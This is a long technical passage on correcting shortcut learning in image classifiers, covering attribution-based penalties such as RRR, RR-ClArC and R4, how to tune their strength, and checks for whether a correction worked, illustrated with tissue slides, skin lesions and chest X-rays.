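Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, moved the penalty from the pixels to the network's internal numbers. Their method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), starts from a concept direction v, which requires only a yes-or-no label per image. If a is the list of numbers that the extractor passes to the head h, the penalty for one example is

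R = (∇ₐh(a) · v)²

The gradient ∇ₐh(a) measures how the output responds to each internal number. Its product with v is the rate at which the output changes as the concept becomes stronger. Squaring this rate penalizes reliance on the concept whether the concept raises or lowers the output.

For a linear head, h(a) = w·a + b, the gradient is w for every example. The penalty is therefore (w·v)², the squared weight along the concept direction. Take the head from the projection example, which adds the tumour evidence to twice the colour, so that w = (1, 2), and let v = (0, 1) be the colour axis:

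1. The weight along v is w·v = 2, so the penalty is 4.
2. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights is 2(w·v)v = (0, 4).
3. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, one step of training on the penalty alone subtracts (0, 0.4) and gives w = (1, 1.6).

The next two steps each cut the colour weight by a fifth, to 1.28 and then 1.02, and leave the weight on tumour evidence unchanged. If the steps continue indefinitely, the weights converge to (1, 0), the same weights produced by merging a projection into the head. In real training, the task loss also acts at every step. It opposes the removal of a useful cue, but it also adjusts the decision threshold as the colour weight shrinks, which a projection alone does not do.

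An inaccurate direction causes the same problem here as in a projection. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the penalty alone would pull the weights towards (−0.32, 0.24). Tumour evidence would then count slightly against cancer, and some reliance on colour would remain. As with a projection, the developer also has to freeze every layer up to the cut.

With several classes, the head has one output per class, and the method takes the gradient of their weighted sum, using a list of class weights m. If every weight is 1, effects on different classes can cancel out. For example, if purple raises the "cancer" output by 2 and lowers the "healthy" output by 2, the effects sum to zero and so does the penalty. Dreyer and colleagues therefore randomly set each class weight to 1 or −1 for each example. Half the time the two signs differ, so the sum is 4 or −4 and its square is 16. The rest of the time the sum is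 0, so the penalty averages 8, which equals the sum of the squared effects, 2² + 2².

The developer can also set the weight to 1 for one class and 0 for the others, so that the network has to ignore the concept only for that class. Dreyer and colleagues tried this on everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, after adding timestamps to half of the training pictures of a fish, the tench. The features that detect timestamps are irrelevant to the tench but help to recognise digital clocks and scoreboards. In VGG-16, both original ClArC methods lowered accuracy on such classes, while RRR and RR-ClArC, applied only to the tench, did not. For the tissue slides, class-specific weights would let a network ignore tint for "healthy" and "cancer" but still use it for "badly stained".

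### What the direction penalty achieved

Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods on four confounders. They brightened X-rays of children's hands from one age group, hid an invisible message in the pixel values of melanoma pictures, and added the timestamps. The fourth confounder, shirt collars in a task about hair colour, was already in the data. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on test images that contain the confounder:

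| Confounder | Uncorrected | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.4% | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| Hidden message | 34.9% | 42.8% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| Timestamp | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| Collar | 82.8% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 90.4% | 92.6% |

Brightness is the closest match to a colour cast, and RRR with a mask over the full image did not help there. Projection did about as well as RR-ClArC's direction penalty in this network. In EfficientNet-B0, however, projection lowered accuracy on the brightened X-rays from 44.3% to 35.1%, while RR-ClArC raised it to 70.3%. So the penalty's main advantage over projection is that it fails less often.

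Dreyer and colleagues report that the penalty lowered performance on images without the confounder by up to 5.5 points, with the largest drop in EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions. They expected some drop because a direction can overlap with valid features. Training VGG-16 with the penalty took about 20% longer than ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 73% longer for RRR, which has to trace gradients back to the pixels. In EfficientNet-B0, RRR took up to 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

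In the three artificial tests, the confounder appeared almost entirely in one class, whereas the Camelyon17 tint appears in both. The penalty can still discourage the head from using colour in Camelyon17, but the head can only switch to tissue features that the frozen extractor already provides.

### Rewarding valid features

A penalty says nothing about which features should replace the shortcut. Blunk, Penzel and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Debiasing*, add a reward for features that experts trust:

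L′ = L_task + λ(Σ_D ‖cᵢ‖ − Σ_E ‖cᵢ‖)

The number cᵢ measures how much feature i influences the predictions. The first sum covers the discouraged features D, and the second covers the encouraged features E.

The minus sign is risky because a model can keep lowering this loss by increasing an encouraged feature's influence without limit. Blunk and colleagues saw this in a task with nine inputs that held only six inputs' worth of information, so the network could choose which ones to use. They encouraged three of the inputs and measured influence by contextual decomposition, which has no upper limit. The mean squared error, close to zero without the reward, rose to 45.5 at λ = 0.01 and to more than nine million at λ = 1. When they used a measure of influence that cannot exceed 1, the error at λ = 1 was 0.005.

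This second measure is the statistical dependence between a feature and the prediction among examples with the same true answer. If a network's predictions for cancerous slides vary with the slides' tint, the tint is influencing them. The measure needs no mask, so it suits colour. Blunk and colleagues tested a version of it on coloured digits, which the network had to classify as low or high. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in training and 50% of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that read every digit correctly would score 75%. Penalising dependence on colour raised test accuracy from 58% to 70%.

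They calculated the measure on batches of 100 images. A batch of that size from the Camelyon17 training set would contain, on average, one slide from each minority group, which is too few to estimate any dependence.

Rewards also do not rule out the shortcut, since a model can use a valid feature and the confounder together. Friedrich and colleagues tested HINT, which rewards attention to the parts of an image that matter. On pictures of clothing with a grey patch in the corner, HINT scored 58.2%, about the same as no correction (58.3%), while RRR scored 89.4%. On skin lesions, though, HINT's heatmaps pointed to the lesion more reliably than RRR's did. Friedrich and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of feedback.

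### One judgment per concept

Drawing masks is slow. In *Closing the Loop with Concept Regularization*, Posada-Moreno and Trimpe (2024) reduce the work by having an algorithm draw them. The algorithm extracts visual concepts from the trained network and marks where each appears in every image. The expert looks at the concepts once and says how important each should be. The developer then trains a second network, or retrains the first, with a penalty on gradients inside the masks of the rejected concepts. The method divides each penalty term by the size of its mask so that large regions do not dominate.

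They tried it on photographs of metal castings, where small holes are the real sign of a defect and the researchers had added a red mark as a confounder. The algorithm found the mark and the halo around it as separate concepts. These are the importance scores before and after correction:

| Network | Holes | Red mark | Halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
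| Only the head retrained | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| New network from scratch | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.51 |

The new network still relied heavily on the halo. These results are preliminary and come from the best of several settings. Posada-Moreno and Trimpe report importance scores but not accuracy. Such scores are weak evidence on their own, because the correction trained the network to lower the gradients that the penalty measures.

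### Satisfying the penalty while using the cue

The main objection to all these methods is that an attribution only estimates which features the model relies on. Training on that estimate can make the attribution look right while the model keeps using the shortcut.

A gradient describes only how the output changes very close to one example. Suppose the head switches from "healthy" to "cancer" when the colour value passes 3, and its output is flat on either side. Pink slides have a value of 1 and purple slides a value of 5. The gradient along colour, and therefore the penalty, is zero for every slide, although colour alone determines the decision. Ross and colleagues knew that gradients can vanish far from the point where the answer changes. They penalised the gradient of the log probability, which worked best in their tests. That gradient stays more even within each class, but using it does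 not remove the problem.

The collar test shows something similar in a real network. RR-ClArC reduced EfficientNet-B0's average sensitivity along the collar direction to almost zero, and accuracy on people with collars rose from 58.3% to 77.6%. But the share of heatmap relevance on the collar fell only from 26.1% to 21.3%, a change within the margin of error. Either the direction missed part of how the network represents collars, or the heatmaps were wrong.

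Friedrich and colleagues measured this gap more systematically on the digits with grey patches. They trained one network with a penalty on input gradients and another with a penalty based on Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap from a late layer. They then checked both networks with each method, and with LIME, which hides parts of an image and records how the prediction changes. The table gives the share of the patch that each heatmap still highlighted:

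| Heatmap used for the check | Uncorrected | Gradient penalty | Grad-CAM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% |

Each correction looks nearly perfect when checked with the attribution method it was trained on, and much less so with other methods. But every figure fell, and the network with the gradient penalty scored 98.8% on the test, the same as that network reached on digits without patches. LIME's 32.1% may therefore be due more to LIME than to the network. Anyone who judges a correction by heatmaps should at least use a different attribution method from the one in the penalty.

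In a second check, Friedrich and colleagues replaced the correct masks with arbitrary ones that covered neither the digit nor the patch. These masks contain no useful information, so they should have no effect. RRR gained 3.3 points from the arbitrary masks and 19.9 from the correct ones. CDEP gained 17.8 points from the arbitrary masks and 18.2 from the correct ones, so nearly all of its improvement on this task was unrelated to what the expert marked.

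Critics of attribution methods often show that a tiny change to an image can transform its heatmap. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that such tests largely ignore whether the model's output changed as well, and so may expose a weakness of the network instead of the attribution method. This matters for someone reading a heatmap, but it does not solve the problem for the penalty, because a gradient that is accurate at one point and different a tiny distance away is still a poor training signal.

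### Penalising the worst case nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, accept the objection and change the penalty to meet it. Their method, R4, looks for the largest gradient anywhere in a range around each image:

R = max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant pixels, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and ξ is a change smaller than ε that affects only the marked pixels. If the gradient for these pixels stays below δ throughout the range, changing them by ε can change the output by at most δε. A small penalty therefore limits how much the cue can affect the output, at least within that range.

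In the example with the switch at 3, a range of 0.5 around each slide would miss the switch, because the output is flat within that range. A range of more than 2 would include the switch, so the loss would penalize it. ε therefore has to be large enough to cover the differences that the shortcut depends on.

Finding the true maximum is not feasible for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. The first tries random changes and keeps the worst. The second follows gradients to search for a bad change, as in building adversarial examples. Both can underestimate the maximum. The third calculates an upper bound by passing a range of values, instead of a single value, through every layer forwards and backwards. This bound is never below the true maximum, but it may be far above it.

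The table gives worst-group accuracy. The "earlier best" combines RRR with a limit on how much the output may change when the marked pixels change.

| Test | Uncorrected | RRR | Earlier best | R4, random | R4, search | R4, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with patches | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Skin images with added patches | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
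| Skin lesions with real coloured patches | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Leaf samples on a visible background | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| Film reviews with a planted name | 0.1% | 64.7% | – | 74.0% | 83.0% | – |

The version with the bound beat the best earlier result on all four image tests, though on the real skin lesions its lead was smaller than the spread between runs. The other two versions were less consistent. Random sampling did worse than the best earlier result on the leaves, with a spread of 29 points between runs, and the search did worse on the real skin lesions.

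In these experiments, masks that were too small did little harm, whereas masks that were too large did the most, because they also penalised valid features. Friedrich and colleagues likewise found that masks covering half of each patch worked almost as well as full ones on the digits. An expert can therefore draw a rough outline, provided it is too small rather than too large. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that a few good masks help more than many poor ones, and they got good results with masks for only 20% of the training images. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) had also reported that a small number of coarse bounding boxes can reduce reliance on spurious features.

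Most of these methods also use weight decay, a standard term that keeps all of a network's weights small. In their appendix, Ghitu and colleagues report that when they held weight decay fixed and varied the share of images with masks, the worst-group accuracy of most methods on the digits did not change at all. It did change when they altered the weight decay. They suspect that in much of the earlier work, weight decay reduced reliance on the shortcut more than the penalty did, or was at least indispensable. Together with CDEP's gains from arbitrary masks, this is a good reason to compare any penalty with a version that uses meaningless feedback.

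The version of R4 with the bound did not depend on weight decay and failed only when it had no masks. But its accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers, and the bounds become looser as networks grow. They did not apply it to the larger pretrained networks in their tests. A developer could apply the same idea to a concept direction by penalising the largest gradient along v over a range of tints, but they did not test this.

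No version of the penalty corrects a shortcut that nobody has marked. Friedrich and colleagues used RRR to stop a network relying on coloured patches beside skin lesions. Its heatmaps then highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, which the team had not known about. The discovery was useful, but the correction may just have moved the network from one shortcut to another.

### Choosing λ

Developers normally choose a setting like λ by the model's accuracy on validation data. As with the EYE penalty, this would favour too weak a setting, because the validation set contains the same shortcut. On the Camelyon17 slides, a successful correction should lower the validation score somewhat.

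Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the task loss and the penalty term are roughly the same size. If the task loss starts at 0.7 and R starts at 0.0007, λ should be about 1,000. In their tests, setting λ wrong by a factor of ten made no significant difference. The rule suits training from scratch, but not a network that already classifies every training slide correctly, because its task loss is near zero and matching the penalty to that would give a λ too small to change anything.

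The best value does not carry over from one method or network to another. For the brightness and collar tests, the best values that Dreyer and colleagues list range from 10⁸ to 5 × 10¹¹ for RR-ClArC and from 0.05 to 5 × 10⁶ for RRR, so a developer has to search over many powers of ten.

The linear head shows what happens at either end. Suppose the task loss pulls the colour weight w₂ towards 2 and equals ½(w₂ − 2)². Adding λw₂² moves the best value to 2 / (1 + 2λ):

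| λ | Colour weight after training |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

When λ is too small, ordinary measures such as validation accuracy stay at their old level and don't reveal the problem. The penalty term hardly falls, and the network does as badly on the minority groups as before. Training for longer can help a little, since Dreyer and colleagues found that weak penalties needed more passes through the data to take effect.

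Raising λ improves accuracy on images with the confounder up to a point, after which accuracy falls. Near that point, the heatmaps in their tests showed the least relevance on the confounder. Beyond it, the heatmaps for brightness and the hidden message stopped making sense. When λ is very large, the task loss no longer matters, and the network in Ross and colleagues' test did no better than guessing. For the tissue slides, this would mean about 50% accuracy in a balanced test, perhaps with the network assigning every slide to the same class.

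A large λ can also make training unstable. With a step size of 0.1, each step on the penalty alone multiplies the colour weight by 1 − 0.2λ. At λ = 1 the weight shrinks by a fifth, and at λ = 10 it jumps from 2 to −2 and back. Above 10 it grows in magnitude with every step, so the penalty increases the reliance it was meant to remove. A smaller step size prevents this. Friedrich and colleagues saw a broadly similar disturbance when they switched RRR on in a network that had already learned the patches. The penalty rose sharply and accuracy collapsed before recovering, which they attributed to insufficient tuning.

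## Testing whether the correction worked

Any of the corrections can fail without an obvious sign, and validation accuracy does not reveal the failure. A developer should instead run the five checks below, in order, on images that were not used to train the network, find the concept direction or choose the settings.

### 1. Accuracy by group on balanced data

The developer first measures average and worst-group accuracy on a test set where the confounder no longer predicts the class. For the tissue slides, this means equal numbers of healthy and cancerous slides from each hospital. Delzer and Bender had 1,700 slides per group, but a smaller set can be enough. If the true accuracy in a group is 80%, the standard error of the accuracy measured on n slides is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). That is 1 percentage point for 1,700 slides, 4 points for 100 and 13 points for ten.

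If all four groups score about equally well, the tint does little harm on slides like these. The result doesn't show how the model would perform on a third hospital's stain, or whether it relies on a shortcut that nobody used to define the groups. A low score in one group could come from the tint or from harder slides in that group.

### 2. Changing the confounder and counting decisions

The second check removes this ambiguity by changing only the tint of a slide. If the decision changes, the tint was the reason. If the confounder is an object, the developer can paste it into clean images. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) cut plasters and other objects out of some skin photographs and pasted them into others. They warn that a pasted object may cover part of the lesion, so the shortcut may not be what changed the decision.

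A control edit helps separate the two. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compares each edit with a placebo that uses the same operation but leaves the suspected cue unchanged, such as swapping one water background for another. For the slides, the placebo could be a small shift between two shades of pink.

An automatic edit can also alter the diagnosis, for instance by blurring the nuclei, and a sound network should then change its decision. An expert therefore has to check a sample of the edits. Alavi derives a limit on the error rate that allows for such mistakes. Leaving out sampling error, it is

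error on validly edited images ≤ e + c / (1 − δ)

where e is the error on ordinary images, c is the share of accepted edits that change the decision, and δ is an upper limit on the share of accepted edits that altered the diagnosis. If an expert checks 40 edits and finds no mistakes, δ is about 10%. With e = 5% and c = 3%, the limit is 8.3%. Sampling error makes it much looser. For 95% confidence, it rises to 18% if the developer measured e and c on 1,000 images each, and to 30% with 200 images each.

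The limit covers only the edits the developer tried, one at a time. Two cues can support a decision so that either one can be changed alone without changing the decision. Suppose the tissue adds 3 to the cancer score, and the tint and a black bar add 2 each. Reversing either the tint or the bar gives 3 − 2 + 2 = 3, so the decision stays the same. Reversing both gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, which flips the decision. The developer should therefore record changes in the score as well as in the decision, and try some edits together.

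Checking the edits matters even more if the developer also trains on them. Alavi simulated a linear classifier on noise-free data in which one remaining shortcut always matched the label. A single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Keeping the weights small made the classifier more tolerant of such errors.

### 3. Remaining sensitivity to the concept

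A developer can also measure how the output responds to the concept inside the network. The usual measure is the TCAV score, the share of images for which a small step along the concept direction raises the output for a given class. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues report the score's distance from 0.5, so 0 means no sensitivity and 0.5 is the maximum.

This score measures how often the concept raises the output, but not by how much. The distance would be 0.5 if purple raised the cancer score by a negligible amount on every slide, but 0 if purple raised it sharply on half the slides and lowered it sharply on the rest.

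A smaller distance can also accompany a larger drop in accuracy. For a skin-lesion network corrected with R-ClArC, adding a microscope rim to the images gave a distance of only 0.07, but accuracy fell from 87% to 60%. On chest X-rays with added brightness, the distance was 0.30, yet accuracy fell only from 81% to 76%. The rim hides part of the picture, which may explain some of the larger drop.

Heatmaps have the same problem. In *Reveal to Revise*, the team added a line of text to some of the training images of one class of skin lesion, then pasted it into every test image:

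| Network | Share of relevance on the text | Accuracy with the text | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, uncorrected | 76.3% | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| VGG-16, RRR | 12.0% | 32.4% | 85.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, uncorrected | 63.9% | 30.2% | 90.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC | 65.6% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

In VGG-16, the heatmaps became much cleaner, but the text still made most predictions wrong. The heatmaps hardly changed in EfficientNet-B0, although the network became far more accurate on images with the text. Pahde and colleagues suggest that A-ClArC teaches the network other ways to decide without directly penalising its use of the text. RRR does penalise that use directly, so a cleaner heatmap after RRR is weak evidence that the correction worked.

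*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports that explanations often missed cues the user did not already know about, especially inconspicuous ones such as a blurred background. Attribution methods could also indicate a shortcut in a model that did not use it.

When the second and third checks disagree, changes in the network's decisions are better evidence than its sensitivity, provided the edits are sound. The sensitivity check is still useful when nobody can make a realistic edit, or when the network relies on the shortcut too weakly for edits to flip many decisions.

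### 4. Damage to clean images and other classes

A network that called every slide healthy would pass the second and third checks, because no edit could change its answer. The developer therefore has to compare the corrected network with the original on clean images, class by class. It helps to count decisions that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right, since equal numbers of each leave accuracy unchanged. The comparison should include classes that the correction was not meant to affect.

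Every tissue slide has some tint, so the developer has to use the balanced test set here. A lower score on the original validation set is not evidence that the correction damaged the model, because part of the old score came from the shortcut.

If accuracy does not fall in any class, the correction probably left intact the features needed to classify these images. Damage to a feature that matters only for a rare tumour could still go unnoticed if the test set has only a few examples of that tumour.

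### 5. A new shortcut in place of the old one

The last check is to search the corrected network for shortcuts again, as if it were a new model. *Reveal to Revise* treats correction as a cycle of finding a shortcut, locating it in the data, revising the model and evaluating it again. Pahde and colleagues ran three rounds on a VGG-16 network for skin lesions, correcting for pen marks, then plasters, then rulers. They kept the earlier penalties so that the network would not relearn a cue.

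| | Pen marks | Plasters | Rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevance, before | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% |
| Share of relevance, after three rounds | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% |
| Accuracy with the object pasted in, before | 71.8% | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Accuracy with the object pasted in, after three rounds | 72.4% | 74.5% | 71.8% |

Accuracy on the original images barely changed, falling from 80.1% to 79.9%. The team found no new shortcuts, but they retrained only the last layers and warn that retraining more of the network might introduce some.

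The search for shortcuts should use more than one method. A network that estimates children's ages from hand X-rays had learned a shortcut based on the letter "L" that radiologists place beside the hand. The images are scaled so that all hands are about the same size, which makes the letter look larger beside a small child's hand. Inspecting the network's internal features revealed the shortcut, but SpRAy produced no cluster for it.

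Correcting one shortcut can also lower accuracy on some groups, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi explains it with a linear model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the right class. Suppose the tissue contributes 2, the tint 1.5 and a black bar 3. On slides where the tint is helpful and the bar misleading, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the model is right. If the developer removes the tint, the total for these slides falls to −1 and the model is wrong. The total for slides where both cues mislead rises from −2.5 to −1, but the model still gets them wrong. In this linear model, correcting more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when accuracy falls on individual groups. Alavi's experiments with deep networks showed the same pattern.

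To notice such a change, the developer has to define groups by every known confounder. Two classes and two yes-or-no confounders make eight groups, and each additional confounder of this kind doubles the number, so the rare groups become even smaller.

### Too few rare images to choose the settings

A developer also needs rare images before the final test, to choose the layer, the value of λ and when to stop training. The Camelyon17 validation set has only two images in each minority group, so one image changes its group's accuracy by 50 points. Each group counts for a quarter of the average group accuracy, so that image changes the average by 50 / 4 = 12.5 points, as much as 49 majority images do.

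With so few images, a bad setting can easily look good. A network with 50% accuracy on minority slides has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If the developer tries 20 settings that each produce this accuracy, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets all four right is 72%. A network with 90% accuracy would get all four right only 66% of the time. Real settings share training data, so their results are not independent, but the developer still has little basis for choosing between them.

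Delzer and Bender ran into this problem repeatedly. In the asymmetric version of the blond-hair task, P-ClArC did best on the validation set when they projected after layer 1, but best on the test set when they projected after layer 6. For the ovarian follicles, where the validation set was less unbalanced but SpRAy had mislabelled some of the images, they judged that choosing among the 20 best-scoring RR-ClArC settings was basically arbitrary. On Squares, however, validation and test scores mostly followed the same trend. Trying fewer settings lowers the risk of picking one that scored well on the validation set by chance.

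Published comparisons often avoid the problem of having too few validation examples from rare groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selected the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods that train without group labels. A hospital with only four validation slides from a rare group could not reliably select a model this way.

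A small number of extra labels may help. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when its method used about 60 group-labelled reference images instead of 599. The method also worked well when its settings were chosen by ordinary validation accuracy, but choosing settings this way requires validation data that resemble the test data, and the Camelyon17 validation set does not.

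### Feedback accuracy

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) proposed a measure that needs no group labels. It uses an expert's verdicts on counterfactual images, made here from the validation set. Feedback accuracy is the share of these images that the expert accepts as real examples of the new class:

feedback accuracy = accepted counterfactuals / all counterfactuals

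The expert accepts an edit to a healthy slide if it made the cells look cancerous and rejects it if it only turned the slide purple. Four edits for each of 200 validation slides give 800 verdicts, and the majority slides are as useful as the rare ones. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, used such verdicts to decide which round of retraining had produced the best model.

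A high score means that the expert agrees with the network about what separates the classes in these edits, but it does not estimate accuracy in a new hospital. The score also depends on the editing algorithm, which may produce poor images or fail to alter a cue the network uses. For larger experiments, the team replaced the expert with a network trained on data without the shortcut, but a developer with such data would have less need for the measure.

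Choosing the network by its feedback accuracy did not prevent a failure on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17. Correction left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause. The edited slides looked plausible to them, but they note that judging such images takes expert knowledge.

### RoentMod: testing and retraining chest X-ray models

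In *RoentMod* (*npj Digital Medicine*, March 2026), Cooke, Jung and colleagues applied several of these checks to models that check a chest X-ray for many diseases at once. They suspected that such models use one disease as a shortcut for another, because very ill patients often have several.

RoentMod takes an X-ray and a short text, such as "right upper lobe mass", and produces an image of the same chest with that finding added. It partly obscures the original with random noise, then removes the noise, guided by the text. It combines RoentGen, an existing generator of chest X-rays, with a public image-editing model, and neither needed further training.

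A radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist assessed 800 edited images between them, without knowing which finding the team had requested. They judged 93% realistic. The requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images for six conditions, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the team dropped those two from the later tests. The edits sometimes changed more than the requested finding. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images edited to add oedema (fluid in the lungs), and in 35% to 50% of those edited to add another condition.

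The team then added single findings to normal X-rays and ran four existing models on the images before and after. To compare models, they converted each prediction to a percentile among that model's predictions for the whole dataset. In all four models, adding one disease changed the predictions for others. Adding a lung mass raised Ark+'s predictions for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, predictions of pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 points. Some of these increases may be legitimate, since an edit meant to add oedema usually enlarged the heart too, but a change in the prediction for a hernia is harder to justify.

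To correct the fault, the team trained a new model on real X-rays from 20,000 patients in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), together with 136,000 synthetic images. They compared it with an existing model trained only on real NIH images. The table gives the AUROC of the existing model, then that of the new one:

| Finding | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
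| Enlarged heart | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
| Oedema | 0.77 → 0.90 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.80 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.68 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.66 → 0.68 |
| Hernia | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.66 → 0.88 | – | 0.78 → 0.90 |
| Lung mass | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.84 → 0.83 |

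CheXpert and PadChest provide the best evidence because they come from hospitals that supplied no images for the new model or RoentGen. The gains on these datasets are mostly small, apart from hernia. The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing shortcuts, because the new model was trained on many extra images and the two models came from different training runs. Ark+, which was trained on far more real data, scored 0.88 for pneumonia on PadChest against the new model's 0.68, even though Ark+ used a lung mass as a shortcut.

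When Cooke and colleagues repeated the editing test, most of the old shortcuts had gone. The new model still predicted pneumonia too often after they added a lung mass, and an enlarged heart too often after they added oedema. It had also learned a shortcut in the opposite direction, tending to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, because each edit had added only one disease. They call this effect slight and suggest adding several findings to the same image or recalibrating the model. Many patients have more than one of these conditions, so the next round of testing would have to include such patients.

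## When corrections keep accuracy and when they cost it

Suppose that 2% of slides are exceptions to the usual link between tint and diagnosis. A network that is right on every other slide and wrong on every exception scores 98%. A corrected network that is right on 90% of both kinds scores 90%, so the correction seems to have lowered accuracy by 8 points. If exceptions made up 10% of slides, both networks would score 90%, and with any larger share, the corrected network would score higher.

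More generally, let L be the points of accuracy that a correction loses on common cases, G the points it gains on rare ones, and r the share of rare cases in use. The correction raises overall accuracy when rG > (1 − r)L, or

r > L / (L + G)

In the example L is 10 and G is 90, which gives the break-even share of 10%.

Which network is better therefore depends on where it will be used. At the two hospitals that supplied the training slides, r may stay near 2%, in which case the shortcut network will make fewer errors. At a hospital where tint has nothing to do with diagnosis and half the slides show cancer, half of all slides break the old link. The shortcut network would score 50% there and the corrected one 90%. The formula also weights all errors equally, although the shortcut network misses every cancer on a pink slide.

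Published averages can hide this dependence. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data, which would give the shortcut network in the example an average of 98%. Its average group accuracy, which weights all groups equally, would be 50%. The corrected network gets 90% on both measures, so the correction lowers the first average by 8 points and raises the second by 40.

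### Five corrections in nine settings

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC's projection and RR-ClArC's direction penalty with three other corrections. They tested them on symmetric and asymmetric versions of four datasets, plus the ovarian follicle dataset. Apart from the follicles, each setting had 1,000 images, with eight training images in each minority group. The smallest follicle group had 93. For each setting, they trained one ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch and applied every correction to it.

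**Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, on a set with equally many images from each group. It assumes the network has already learned the valid features and merely gives the shortcut too much weight. The smallest group limits the size of this set, which was 32 images here, or 372 for the follicles.

**Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation (Group DRO)** aims to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. At each step, it updates the network on all groups but gives more weight to those that have had high losses. It also adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a setting. The addition for a group of 8 images is seven times as large as for a group of 392. Strong weight decay makes the network less likely to memorise the rare images.

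**Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD)**, which needs no group labels, retrains the network on edited images that a teacher has rejected. For example, if an edit only turns a healthy slide purple, CFKD adds the edited slide to the training data as a purple healthy example, a kind the data lacked.

Each cell lists average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

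| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
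| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
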